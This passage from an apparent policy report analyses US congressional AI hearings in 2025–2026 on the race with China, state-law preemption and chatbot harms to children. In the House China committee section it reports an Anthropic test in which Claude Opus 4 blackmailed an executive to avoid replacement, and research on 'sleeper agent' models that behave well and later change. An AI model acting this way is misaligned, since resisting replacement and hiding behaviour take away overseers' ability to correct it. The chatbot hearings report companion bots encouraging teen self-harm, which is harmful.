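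After the hearing, nine senators sent Altman harder questions in writing. Three of them had not spoken at the hearing, including Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican. Wicker noted that Altman expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion before it was superhuman in general, and asked whether Congress should ban such persuasion. Altman answered that OpenAI's systems had "robust guardrails" and did not say whether he favored a ban. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, sent 20 questions, including whether OpenAI still kept the voluntary safety commitments it had made under Biden. Altman wrote that the company "continues to prioritize" safe development, an indirect answer that Schatz could have followed up on in person.

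### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the hearing as a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders, including Altman. The table compares his positions with those he took when testifying before Blumenthal in May 2023.

| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Proposed that an agency license models above a capability threshold | Said that a heavy-handed approval process like Europe's would be "disastrous" |
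| Standards | Wanted government tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself | Said that federal standards could help but were not needed, and that industry should develop them first |
| Outside testing | Asked for independent audits | Called outside testers a "critical part" of OpenAI's process, in answer to a question about voluntary testing |
| AGI | Gave its arrival as a reason for licensing | Expected it "during President Trump's time in office" and asked for light regulation |

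The last row is the most striking. In 2023, Altman wanted licensing because he thought AGI was coming. Two years later, he thought it was less than four years away, which by his earlier reasoning made the case for licensing stronger.

Altman's "disastrous" remark was a reply to Cruz, who had asked how harmful it would be if America copied the European Union and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process". Few witnesses would have defended a process described in those words. Altman's own 2023 proposal was narrower, and no senator reminded him of it or asked whether he still supported it.

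He was also less absolute in other answers. Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough for now, and Altman said no, adding that "some policy is good". He told Klobuchar that regulating according to risk made sense. At the hearing, Cantwell asked the witnesses to answer yes or no on whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set AI standards, and Altman was the only one who did not say yes. In his written answers, though, he named several useful tasks for NIST, including developing better ways to measure what models can do and helping to make different countries' rules for frontier models compatible.

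### Why his position changed

The questions had changed. In 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked witnesses which reforms they wanted in case people used AI to kill everyone. In 2025, Sheehy asked them to say, in five words or less, what they needed from government to win the race. Altman replied, "Allow supply chain. Sensible policy". Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, later asked what would help the country to "dominate this space". Altman listed infrastructure, permission to train on data, light regulation and foreign talent. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, called the lawmakers "largely friendly and deferential". But in 2023, Altman had proposed licensing in his opening statement, before anyone asked him a question, so friendlier questions cannot fully explain why he later asked for light regulation.

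The change of chair probably mattered more. Blumenthal already wanted rules in 2023, while Cruz, minutes before Altman spoke, criticised companies that supported them. Smith's position supports this explanation. Microsoft had also backed licensing for the most capable models in 2023, but at Cruz's hearing Smith agreed with Altman and warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels". Because both companies changed position in the same direction, the cause probably lay partly outside either of them. They are not independent cases, though, because Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and depended on its models.

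OpenAI also wanted much more from the government than in 2023. In January 2025, Altman joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centers, which would need electricity, permits and foreign investment. Three days before the hearing, OpenAI announced a new corporate structure, partly to make it easier to raise money. OpenAI therefore had good reasons to oppose delays and to please the senators who might remove them.

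Altman explained that, having learned more about how the world works, he was "more afraid that it could go too far". He may have been sincere. He told Schmitt that OpenAI often had to launch new features later in Europe because of lengthy approval processes, so he had some experience of what he was warning against. His stated fears also matched his company's interests, and the transcript does not show how much each influenced his position.

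### The case for a race

Cruz argued that the country that leads in AI will shape the global order, and he used Europe as an example of how to lose. He said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 per cent larger, which he credited to Washington's light regulation of the early internet. On the day of the hearing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025) made the same comparison. Afterward, Cruz said that losing to China would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. This is still the competitiveness framing, because the catastrophe he meant was China winning.

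About 78 per cent of the world's people live outside China and the United States, and Smith expected the country whose technology they adopt to win the race. He pointed to Huawei, the Chinese company whose subsidised telecommunications equipment many countries bought and then found hard to replace. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, added that AI models would carry the values of the countries that built them on matters such as privacy, speech and religion. On this view, an American lead protects people abroad as well as American companies.

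Parts of the case are weaker than they sound. Cruz attributed America's faster growth than Europe's to both technology and shale energy, and shale has nothing to do with how governments regulate software. He also cited a ten-year ban on internet taxes that he said Congress had passed in 1998. That ban originally ran for three years, though Congress later extended it, and it concerned taxes rather than safety or discrimination.

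Participants also disagreed about what winning would mean. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether the goal was for other countries to build on American technology or for their citizens to use American products. Altman thought the two went together. Sullivan was more worried that American investors were helping China make its military more lethal. The distinction affects policy because selling chips widely helps win customers but may hurt in a contest for military power.

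Critics object that talk of a race pushes other risks out of view, and the count partly supports them. Half of the senators raised near-term harms, and three of the 12 Democrats (Markey, Klobuchar and Fetterman) did not mention the race at all. But loss of control almost disappeared from the discussion. Altman had written to the committee that human-level AI was probably less than four years away, yet no senator asked him what would happen if he was right. Some of that silence is explained by the subject Cruz had chosen for the hearing, which was computing and innovation.

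The race framing can include safety. In his written statement, Smith argued that other countries will use American AI only if they trust it. Klobuchar wanted rules so that scams and misuse would not set the technology back. Cantwell thought common standards would help American companies move faster. Senators could have used any of these arguments to support mandatory testing, but most of the discussion of government's role at this hearing concerned electricity, permits, research money and exports.

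### The race in other committees

On July 23, 2025, the White House published an AI strategy called "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan", which had the same main title as Cruz's hearing 11 weeks earlier. That September, a Senate Commerce subcommittee chaired by Ted Budd of North Carolina held a hearing on the plan, titled "AI've Got a Plan". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd*, he said that the private sector would be key to "remaining ahead of Chinese state-backed AI developers" and warned that the United States could lose the race because of an energy shortage.

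House Republicans used similar language. At a February 2026 House Science Committee hearing on federal permits for data centers, Babin said that if America failed to lead, it risked "allowing authoritarian systems to dictate the future" of AI (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Powering America's AI Future*). He presented a fairly technical question about construction as part of a contest between political systems, which gives members a reason to care about it.

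In January 2026, *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* linked the White House plan to the work of a bipartisan House task force that Obernolte, a California Republican, had led with Ted Lieu, a Democrat. The task force had published 89 recommendations in December 2024. Obernolte said that many of them matched the plan, including those for more computing power for researchers, AI education in schools and better evaluation of AI systems. These proposals came before the race hearings, and members could support them without caring much about China.

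A House Judiciary subcommittee took up state laws on September 18, 2025, in a hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The title made the majority's preference for a national approach fairly clear. The danger raised in the Commerce hearing was that America would regulate like Europe, while here it was that the country would regulate like California. Both framings lead to the same remedy, preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

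Republican chairs did not always use the language of a race. For example, a Senate Commerce subcommittee titled its March 3, 2026 hearing "Less Hype, More Help". Chairs also could not always get the witnesses they wanted, and Nvidia's chief executive declined to attend a Senate Banking hearing in 2026. Altman, Su, Intrator and Smith had good reason to accept Cruz's invitation to discuss removing restraints on their industry.

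### A sandbox and a ban on state laws

Cruz announced his own bill before any of the four executives spoke. He said he would soon propose a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies try out products under relaxed rules, to remove barriers to using AI and "prevent needless state overregulation". He presented the SANDBOX Act at Budd's hearing in September. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* describes the act as a way to use AI where "outdated federal regulations" stand in the way. That description does not mention state rules. The witnesses in May cannot have given him the idea, but their complaints about permits and slow approvals may have helped him argue for it.

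Ten of the 22 senators mentioned laws or bills of their own, including ones they were about to introduce. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had reintroduced a bill on testing AI the day before, and Young was introducing one that day on public education about AI. Markey described two of his own. These senators mainly used the hearing to win support for proposals they had already made, as the case-making account of hearings predicts.

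The clearest example is Cruz's last question, in which he asked whether the witnesses would support a "10-year learning period" in which states could not issue comprehensive AI regulation, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but liked the idea of "one Federal approach focused on light touch". Su wanted an aligned federal approach with thoughtful regulation, and Intrator agreed with both. Smith noted that the idea built on an article Cruz had written the year before with former Texas senator Phil Gramm. Smith wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews", although earlier in the hearing he had warned against preapproval requirements.

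Within days, House Republicans added a ten-year ban, often called the moratorium, on enforcing state AI laws to their budget bill, which the House passed on May 22. The four executives had endorsed a single federal approach, but the moratorium blocked the states without creating one. Its supporters could still say that the industry's leaders wanted relief from a patchwork of state rules. When Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked at the hearing whether any witness disagreed with Altman that such a patchwork would be "quite bad", none did.

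Cruz rewrote the moratorium to tie it to federal broadband money, then negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on his committee. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, arguing that Congress should not block the states until it had itself protected children, creative workers and people's privacy. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

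That vote is a good test of how much the race framing had influenced senators. Seventeen of the 22 senators had spoken about competition in May, yet all of them voted to let states keep regulating. They may have accepted that framing without thinking that state laws would make the US lose. Some may have joined the winning side once the provision was sure to fail. Blackburn's objections concerned near-term harms, which Cruz's witnesses had said little about. She had not attended the hearing, but afterward she asked Altman in writing about AI companies' use of copyrighted work.

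### The Great American AI Act

A more limited form of preemption returned a year later. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to collect comments before introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The first title of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, drafted by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), deals with the governance of frontier AI. Other parts cover the workforce, cybersecurity, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft appeared shortly after the Illinois legislature passed a safety bill for frontier models, so it was becoming more urgent to decide whether the states or the federal government should regulate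 them.

Section 121 would bar states and cities for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The moratorium would have lasted ten years and covered far more. The wording of Section 121 appears to leave states free to regulate many uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, although courts might have to decide where development ends and use begins. The draft would also put federal requirements on companies that build frontier models, which brings it closer than the moratorium to the single federal approach that witnesses had supported in May 2025.

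Their testimony should not get the credit for the bill, though. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state laws. A year of warnings about China had not produced one. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, the Anthropic model that could break into computer systems, had moved her to back the bill. This is her own account, and she had an interest in explaining to other Democrats why she had accepted preemption. It still fits the bill's text, which places new duties on American developers. A bill aimed only at winning a race would have little need for them.

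Critics thought those duties were too weak given what the companies would get in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that took its audits and transparency reports for frontier developers from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

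## The House China committee and advanced AI, 2025 and 2026

On June 25, 2025, seven weeks after Cruz's hearing, the House Select Committee on China held its own hearing on the AI race, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". According to the committee's notice, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), members would examine how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes". John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the committee, said in his opening statement that "We are in a new Cold War". Although the notice and the title were about rivalry, members of both parties also asked about loss of control.

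There were three witnesses. Thomas Mahnken ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank. Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, handled government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, was the only witness from an AI company.

### What the witnesses said about powerful AI

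In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the official transcript of a House Select Committee on China hearing, Mahnken said the United States could fall behind by slowing itself down out of fear or by carelessly letting China take its inventions and data. He said little about AI escaping human control and worried more that Chinese commanders, who in his account treat war as a science with correct answers, would trust AI too much and attack Taiwan because of it. He said AI might be a great way for them "to not win a war but get into a war".

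Beall argued that the country was in two races, one with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and the other toward artificial superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such systems. To beat China, he wanted better protection of American chips and models, and faster deployment through "deregulation and acceleration". To prepare for superintelligence, he asked Congress for a classified program to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization. He also suggested narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. But both races involve the same companies, chips and models, so accelerating to beat China would presumably leave less time to prepare for superintelligence.

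In his written testimony, Clark (2025) called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because safety mattered too. He compared powerful AI to "a country of geniuses in a data center" and said companies might be able to build it by late 2026 or early 2027. He warned that people could misuse such systems, and that the systems could act in ways their makers did not intend.

His example of unintended action was an experiment with Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers had it work as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an executive would soon replace it with another system. The emails also revealed that the executive was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to expose the affair unless the executive left it running. Clark stressed that this was an extreme test and that Anthropic had not seen such behavior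 in real use. He concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China".

The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because Clark had just said that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly when tested. His better evidence was Anthropic's finding that models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek posed the same misuse dangers as American ones but lacked the safeguards. He recommended stronger controls on chip exports to China, federal testing of models and faster adoption of AI by government agencies. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and sells AI, so it would benefit commercially from the export controls and faster adoption.

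### Which members took it up

Fourteen members spoke, and four of them, two from each party, raised loss of control. At Cruz's hearing, catastrophe had barely come up.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the ranking member, used all three framings in his opening statement. He showed a therapy chatbot encouraging a teenager to get rid of his parents, a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", but added that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe.

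Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail experiment and asked Clark whether he should worry. Clark said no, because American companies publish such findings, while nobody would hear about the same behavior in a Chinese model. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that Anthropic's research had shown that such a "sleeper agent" was possible and that one of the company's teams would need about a month to test a single model for it, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

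Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was concerned that AI would soon do its own research and development. He asked what red line China must not cross. Beall answered that it was the point where a system can build its own successors, which would be as dangerous in California as in Beijing. Moran agreed and finished by saying that America had to win the race.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would then have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

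Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, called the June hearing the most "AGI-serious" congressional discussion in history. That label better suits the Senate hearing of July 2023, where catastrophe was the main concern of all three witnesses. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes the June hearing as focused on beating China but with substantive attention to safety, which fits the transcript better.

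### One premise, opposite remedies

Nearly everyone in the room accepted that China was advancing quickly. What they wanted done about it depended on which danger they feared most.

Moolenaar feared that the Chinese Communist Party would lead in AI, so he wanted "airtight" export controls. Clark agreed that the competition "fundamentally runs on compute", meaning chips and data centers. Others worried more about losing momentum. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project and complained that Congress was about to cut tax credits for the clean energy that AI would need. Moran thought Americans would win if government got out of their way.

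Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wanted to win, but he argued that American rules would not restrain China. He called for an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI, especially in weapons. When he asked Mahnken which norms it should contain, Mahnken said the world was still very far from that point.

These remedies are partly compatible. Beall said the two countries' relative speed was what mattered, so the United States could slow China down, add federal rules and still stay ahead. Amodei had made a similar argument to senators in 2023. This argument holds only if the leading country uses some of its lead to work on safety, and nobody at the hearing said how large a lead would be enough.

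Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether getting safety right would slow the country down. Clark said he saw no tradeoff so far and compared safety features to airbags, which help carmakers sell cars. Mahnken said that giving safety too much priority would "absolutely" reduce speed. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk.

Clark was less confident when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked him about mandatory outside checks on high-risk uses of AI. He said the question showed how hard it is to weigh safety against moving as quickly as possible. He thought a requirement would be premature and hoped for agreed tests within a year, which by his own forecast would be roughly six months before powerful AI arrived.

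The witnesses also gave opponents of state regulation less support than Cruz's panel had. When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, none of the three endorsed it. Mahnken wanted more details, Beall preferred federal rules with preemption, and Clark said that without a federal framework Congress should keep the option of state-level action.

### The DeepSeek hearing

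Eleven weeks earlier, on April 8, 2025, a House Science subcommittee had held a hearing on DeepSeek, whose R1 model had surprised policymakers in Washington that January. Three of the witnesses came from think tanks: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress. The fourth was Julia Stoyanovich of New York University.

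Hendrix and Lennett's *Transcript: House Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025) records four opening statements by members, all mainly about American leadership. Jay Obernolte, who chaired the hearing, warned that DeepSeek could give the Chinese government access to users' private data. He also feared that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would become the basis of the world's AI systems. He and Brian Babin, the chair of the full committee, favored light regulation. The senior Democrats, Haley Stevens and Zoe Lofgren, accepted that China was a serious competitor but criticized the Trump administration for firing scientists. Lofgren also criticized it for canceling research and training grants.

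Obernolte raised catastrophic misuse once. He cited an evaluation, apparently by Anthropic, that found DeepSeek's model the least effective of those tested at blocking information about biological weapons. He used this to argue that Chinese AI must not dominate the market, as Clark did in June. None of the four members mentioned loss of control in their opening statements. In his testimony, Thierer quoted another House chairman calling China's rise in advanced computing an "existential threat", whereas in June Tokuda used "existential" for the danger from superintelligence.

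Timing probably explains part of the difference between the hearings, since Anthropic published the blackmail experiment in May, between the two. Although nobody was hurt, the experiment worked somewhat like a focusing event because it gave members without technical training a simple story to ask about.

### Bills on chips and Chinese models

Four of the bills that came up at the June hearing dealt with chip exports, Chinese models or AGI. The table gives the speakers' descriptions of each.

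| Bill | What it would do | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks on advanced AI chips and make companies report diverted ones | Smuggling |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models | Government data reaching China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Stop China from using restricted chips through cloud services | A gap in export controls |
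| AGI Safety Act (planned) | Require AGI to align with human values and obey the laws that apply to people | Unsafe AGI from any country |

The first three follow from the competitiveness framing, and nobody described them as protection against loss of control. The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced that day, covers more countries than they mentioned aloud. It would also require a federal council to keep a database of AI developed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the news site MeriTalk.

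Only Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act dealt with the behavior of American systems, and its central requirement, that developers prove AGI is aligned with human values, would be hard to enforce. Beall told the committee that developers grow AI systems rather than build them, and cannot open them up and reason about the details. If he is right, developers could not provide that proof, and the law would either block AGI entirely or become a formality.

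All four proposals predated the testimony. Moolenaar had already introduced the chip bill, the bill on cloud access dated from the previous Congress, and Krishnamoorthi described the other two before any witness spoke. When Krishnamoorthi asked Clark about the No Adversarial AI Act, Clark called it "eminently sensible" but wanted to read the details. The committee seems to have been collecting endorsements. Krishnamoorthi also mentioned an earlier meeting at which Clark had told him about using Claude to analyse a diary, and if Clark influenced his thinking, it may well have been there.

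Beall's idea of a federal testing program more closely matches a bill from outside the committee, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced three months later. Their testing bill covers the same two dangers, loss of control and weaponization. Earlier witnesses had also recommended federal tests, so Beall was at most one of many influences.

### Khanna's hearings in 2026

Khanna succeeded Krishnamoorthi as ranking member in early 2026, and the two disagreed about chip sales to China. Krishnamoorthi had co-sponsored a bill to block sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and Moolenaar had criticised President Trump for allowing the sales. Khanna said in February that he was open to selling China older Nvidia chips, according to New India Abroad's *Ro Khanna open to Nvidia H200 sales*.

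At an official committee hearing on April 16, 2026, about China's efforts to acquire American AI, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, contradicted what Krishnamoorthi had said about China's goals. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and were not trying to achieve AGI (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). If he is right, the United States has less reason to race toward AGI, and Beijing would give up less by agreeing to a pause, though Chinese companies might still pursue AGI on their own.

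On September 23, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping at the White House, Khanna led what he called a "virtual hearing" on AI. News coverage could easily make it look like an ordinary committee hearing. *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (Revell, 2026) reported that Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, testified about simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises.

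Khanna's event was almost certainly a shadow hearing, in which members of the minority copy the form of a hearing without its powers, rather than an official one. Khanna belonged to the minority and had no power to call an official hearing. The announcement in the House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Press Releases* lists him as the only convener. The full committee had held an official hearing on import controls a week earlier.

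The announcement called for a US-China agreement to "responsibly pace the development of AI" and address shared risks, including loss of control. That subject would not have needed a chairman's approval. Khanna's focus had shifted somewhat since June 2025, when he asked Clark about outside checks and jobs but not about loss of control.

Democrats continued to support both talks and export controls. All 11 Democrats on the committee urged Trump to make AI a central topic with Xi. Another group of Democrats had asked for diplomacy five days earlier (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Meanwhile, Democratic senators were pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi during a dispute about chip exports (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Two Republicans had raised loss of control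 at the 2025 hearing, but these appeals for diplomacy came from Democrats.

Khanna held another shadow hearing in early December. The witnesses were Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had attended Schumer's forum on AI risks; Ben Angel Chang of the Center for American Continuity; and Janet Egan of the Institute for Progress. IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) reports that Khanna recalled five principles for a treaty with China, which he had set out at the Democrats' previous shadow hearing. The principles were a global pause on self-improving AI, a global pause on AGI, mandatory kill switches, mandatory audits, and verification that Beijing was complying. Whether China would accept a pause was also in dispute in the Senate that autumn.

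Khanna kept the race framing. He said that losing to China would be "an economic and national security nightmare" and that Congress could not regulate and tax AI if the best models were Chinese. But he also said that if the United States won without attention to safety, millions of people would lose their livelihoods, and terrorists and other groups could develop biological weapons. He conceded that no comprehensive treaty would come soon under Trump, and proposed starting with narrower cooperation, such as protecting the internet from AI-driven attacks. He argued that Chinese models that anyone can download have fewer safeguards, but that a collapse of critical infrastructure would hurt China as much as the United States. Khanna used the weakness of Chinese safeguards to argue that Xi had a reason to cooperate, whereas Obernolte had used it in 2025 to argue for American dominance.

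## The hearings on chatbots and children, 2025

On September 16, 2025, three parents told senators what had happened to their sons after the boys used AI chatbots. Two of them, aged 14 and 16, had died by suicide, and the third was living in a treatment center. Josh Hawley held the hearing as chair of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. According to the committee's transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), seven senators attended, and none mentioned China or loss of control. At Cruz's hearing four months earlier, most senators had talked about competition.

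### Who came and who did not

One mother, testifying as Jane Doe, told her story publicly for the first time. She and Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Florida, were suing the company behind Character.AI, its founders, and Google. Character.AI is an app on which users talk to invented characters. Matthew Raine, a father from California, was suing OpenAI over ChatGPT.

The other two witnesses were experts. Robbie Torney came from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. It also advocates for new rules, according to *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025). Mitch Prinstein represented the American Psychological Association and had testified to the full committee about social media in 2023.

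Hawley said he had invited "representatives from the companies", but nobody came. The only company he named was Meta, and he had asked its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to attend or send someone. Marsha Blackburn twice read out her office phone number for Zuckerberg and other executives to call, and suggested a subpoena. Two days later, Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

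### What a parent can tell a committee

While an expert usually describes a risk to a population, a bereaved parent describes what happened to one person using one product, which quickly raises the question of who is responsible. Doe testified that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration, arguing that a contract her son accepted at 15 limited its liability to $100. The company had not let Garcia see her son's last messages, which it called trade secrets. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw the model his son had used.

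These parents also had written evidence, the long records they had found of their sons' conversations with the chatbots. Hawley displayed posters with passages from Doe's records. He spent his whole first round of questions on her, mostly asking her to confirm what he already knew, and turned last to the $100.

The two kinds of witness answered Durbin's questions differently. He asked Prinstein what signs a parent should look for, and Prinstein explained how adolescent brains respond to positive feedback. Durbin said, "I'm looking for the warning signs," and then asked the parents. They described boys who stopped eating, gave up fishing trips, or began to avoid a father they had talked to several nights a week.

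Richard Blumenthal turned the parents' accounts into an argument about product liability. He compared a chatbot to a car with defective brakes, and said companies were blaming parents for the crash. Katie Britt asked each witness for the one change that would help most. Garcia and Torney wanted age checks that would keep minors away from companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. Prinstein wanted frequent reminders that a chatbot is not human, a ban on chatbots posing as therapists, limits on the use of children's data, and clear rules on liability. Raine said parental controls were the minimum. He also said he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way one had talked to his son, a concern that age limits would not address.

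The parents could show that their own families had suffered terrible harm, but not how common such harm is. Torney called their cases "the tip of the iceberg" and cited polling that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, which doesn't show how many were harmed. His group's tests were more relevant. When its researchers posed as teenagers and made obvious references to suicide, Meta's chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one conversation in five.

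All five witnesses were under oath, but the parents were making allegations from unfinished lawsuits, and nobody from the companies was there to dispute them. Amy Klobuchar noted that ChatGPT had referred Raine's son to a suicide hotline several times. She took this as proof that the safeguards were inadequate, while a lawyer for OpenAI would presumably have presented it as a defense. Hawley quoted leaked Meta guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and asked the two mothers whether this had happened to their sons. He conceded that their sons had used another company's product, but called it "the same policy". Garcia agreed, though she could confirm only what her son had received, not that the two companies had the same rules.

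### The House asks clinicians

On November 18, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Innovation with Integrity: Examining the Risks and Benefits of AI Chatbots". The committee's *Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Hearing on November 18, 2025* (2025) lists as witnesses two psychiatrists, Marlynn Wei and John Torous, and Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford. The panel included no parents or company representatives.

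The majority's framing was more mixed than that of Hawley, who had opened by saying that companies were harming children only for profit. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Joyce Announce Oversight and Investigations Hearing* (2025) paired the safety of children with "AI innovation and global leadership". John Joyce, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the hearing, later called it a "balanced, frank conversation", according to the committee's *Subcommittee on O&I Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbots*. Democrats also acknowledged the benefits. Clarke (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, credited chatbots with summarising vast amounts of information in seconds.

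Members still took turns lamenting cases of psychosis and suicide, LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittee seeks answers to mental health issues*, and they asked the experts about safety risks and what lawmakers should do about them. Much of the discussion was about data privacy. King (2025), in *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, explained that the federal health privacy law does not cover general-purpose chatbots, although people increasingly consult them about their mental health. Torous said that companies should obtain explicit consent before training AI on such conversations, "not a checkbox buried in the terms and conditions", as KATC, a Louisiana television station, reported. Both points support general rules for the whole industry and do not depend on an injured person or a particular product.

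The sharpest dispute was over whether to block state AI laws. Democrats criticised Republicans for holding a safety hearing amid reports that the party might use the annual defense bill to block them (Miller, 2025, *US Democrats criticize attempts to block state AI laws*, for the news service MLex). In September, Klobuchar had asked whether anyone thought it a good idea to stop states from regulating AI, and no witness said yes.

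The same House committee had already discussed chatbots on September 3, at a hearing on AI in health care. Fierce Healthcare's *Lawmakers air concerns about risks of AI chatbots for mental health support* lists the American Psychological Association among the organisations represented and notes that members offered no proposals. Thirteen days later, the association testified alongside three parents in the Senate. Senator Durbin announced a bill in his opening statement at that hearing, before any of the parents had spoken.

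### The bills that followed

At the end of September, Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people harmed by AI systems sue the companies in federal court. Several other proposals advanced further, but in October 2026 the House and Senate were still divided over how to protect children online.

| Bill | Introduced | Lead sponsors | Main remedy | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
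| GUARD Act | October 28, 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | No AI companions for minors, age checks, criminal penalties | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0, April 30, 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | April 28, 2026 | Cruz, Schatz | Family accounts that parents control | Senate Commerce Committee approved it, August 5, 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | March 2026 | Markey | Limits on manipulative design, advertising and use of minors' data | Senate Commerce Committee approved it, August 5, 2026 |
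| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) | May 2025 | Blackburn, Blumenthal | Duty on social media platforms to prevent certain harms to minors | Senate Commerce Committee approved it, August 5, 2026 |
| KIDS Act | By March 2026 | House Republicans, later with Democrats | Federal minimum standards for children's safety online | House passed it, June 29, 2026 |

The GUARD Act follows the testimony most closely. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, it would ban AI companions for minors, which Torney had asked for in almost those words. It would also make chatbots disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials, as Prinstein had recommended. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves.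 Garcia had told senators that an adult who sent her son such messages would be in prison.

Hawley may have changed his priorities after the hearing. He ended it by saying that Congress should start by letting victims sue, and that he had already introduced a bill to do so. Six weeks later, he instead introduced a bill to ban companions and require age checks. Torney had put both measures first, and Garcia had also asked for age checks. Blumenthal said during the hearing that his and Hawley's broad AI framework might cover chatbots, but that the parents' accounts demanded "action on its own as a separate issue". His remark is better evidence of learning than most of what senators say to witnesses, because a separate bill followed. But legislators had already tried age checks and bans for social media, and Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for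 Children*, a report for ITIF, criticizes many chatbot bills for simply copying them.

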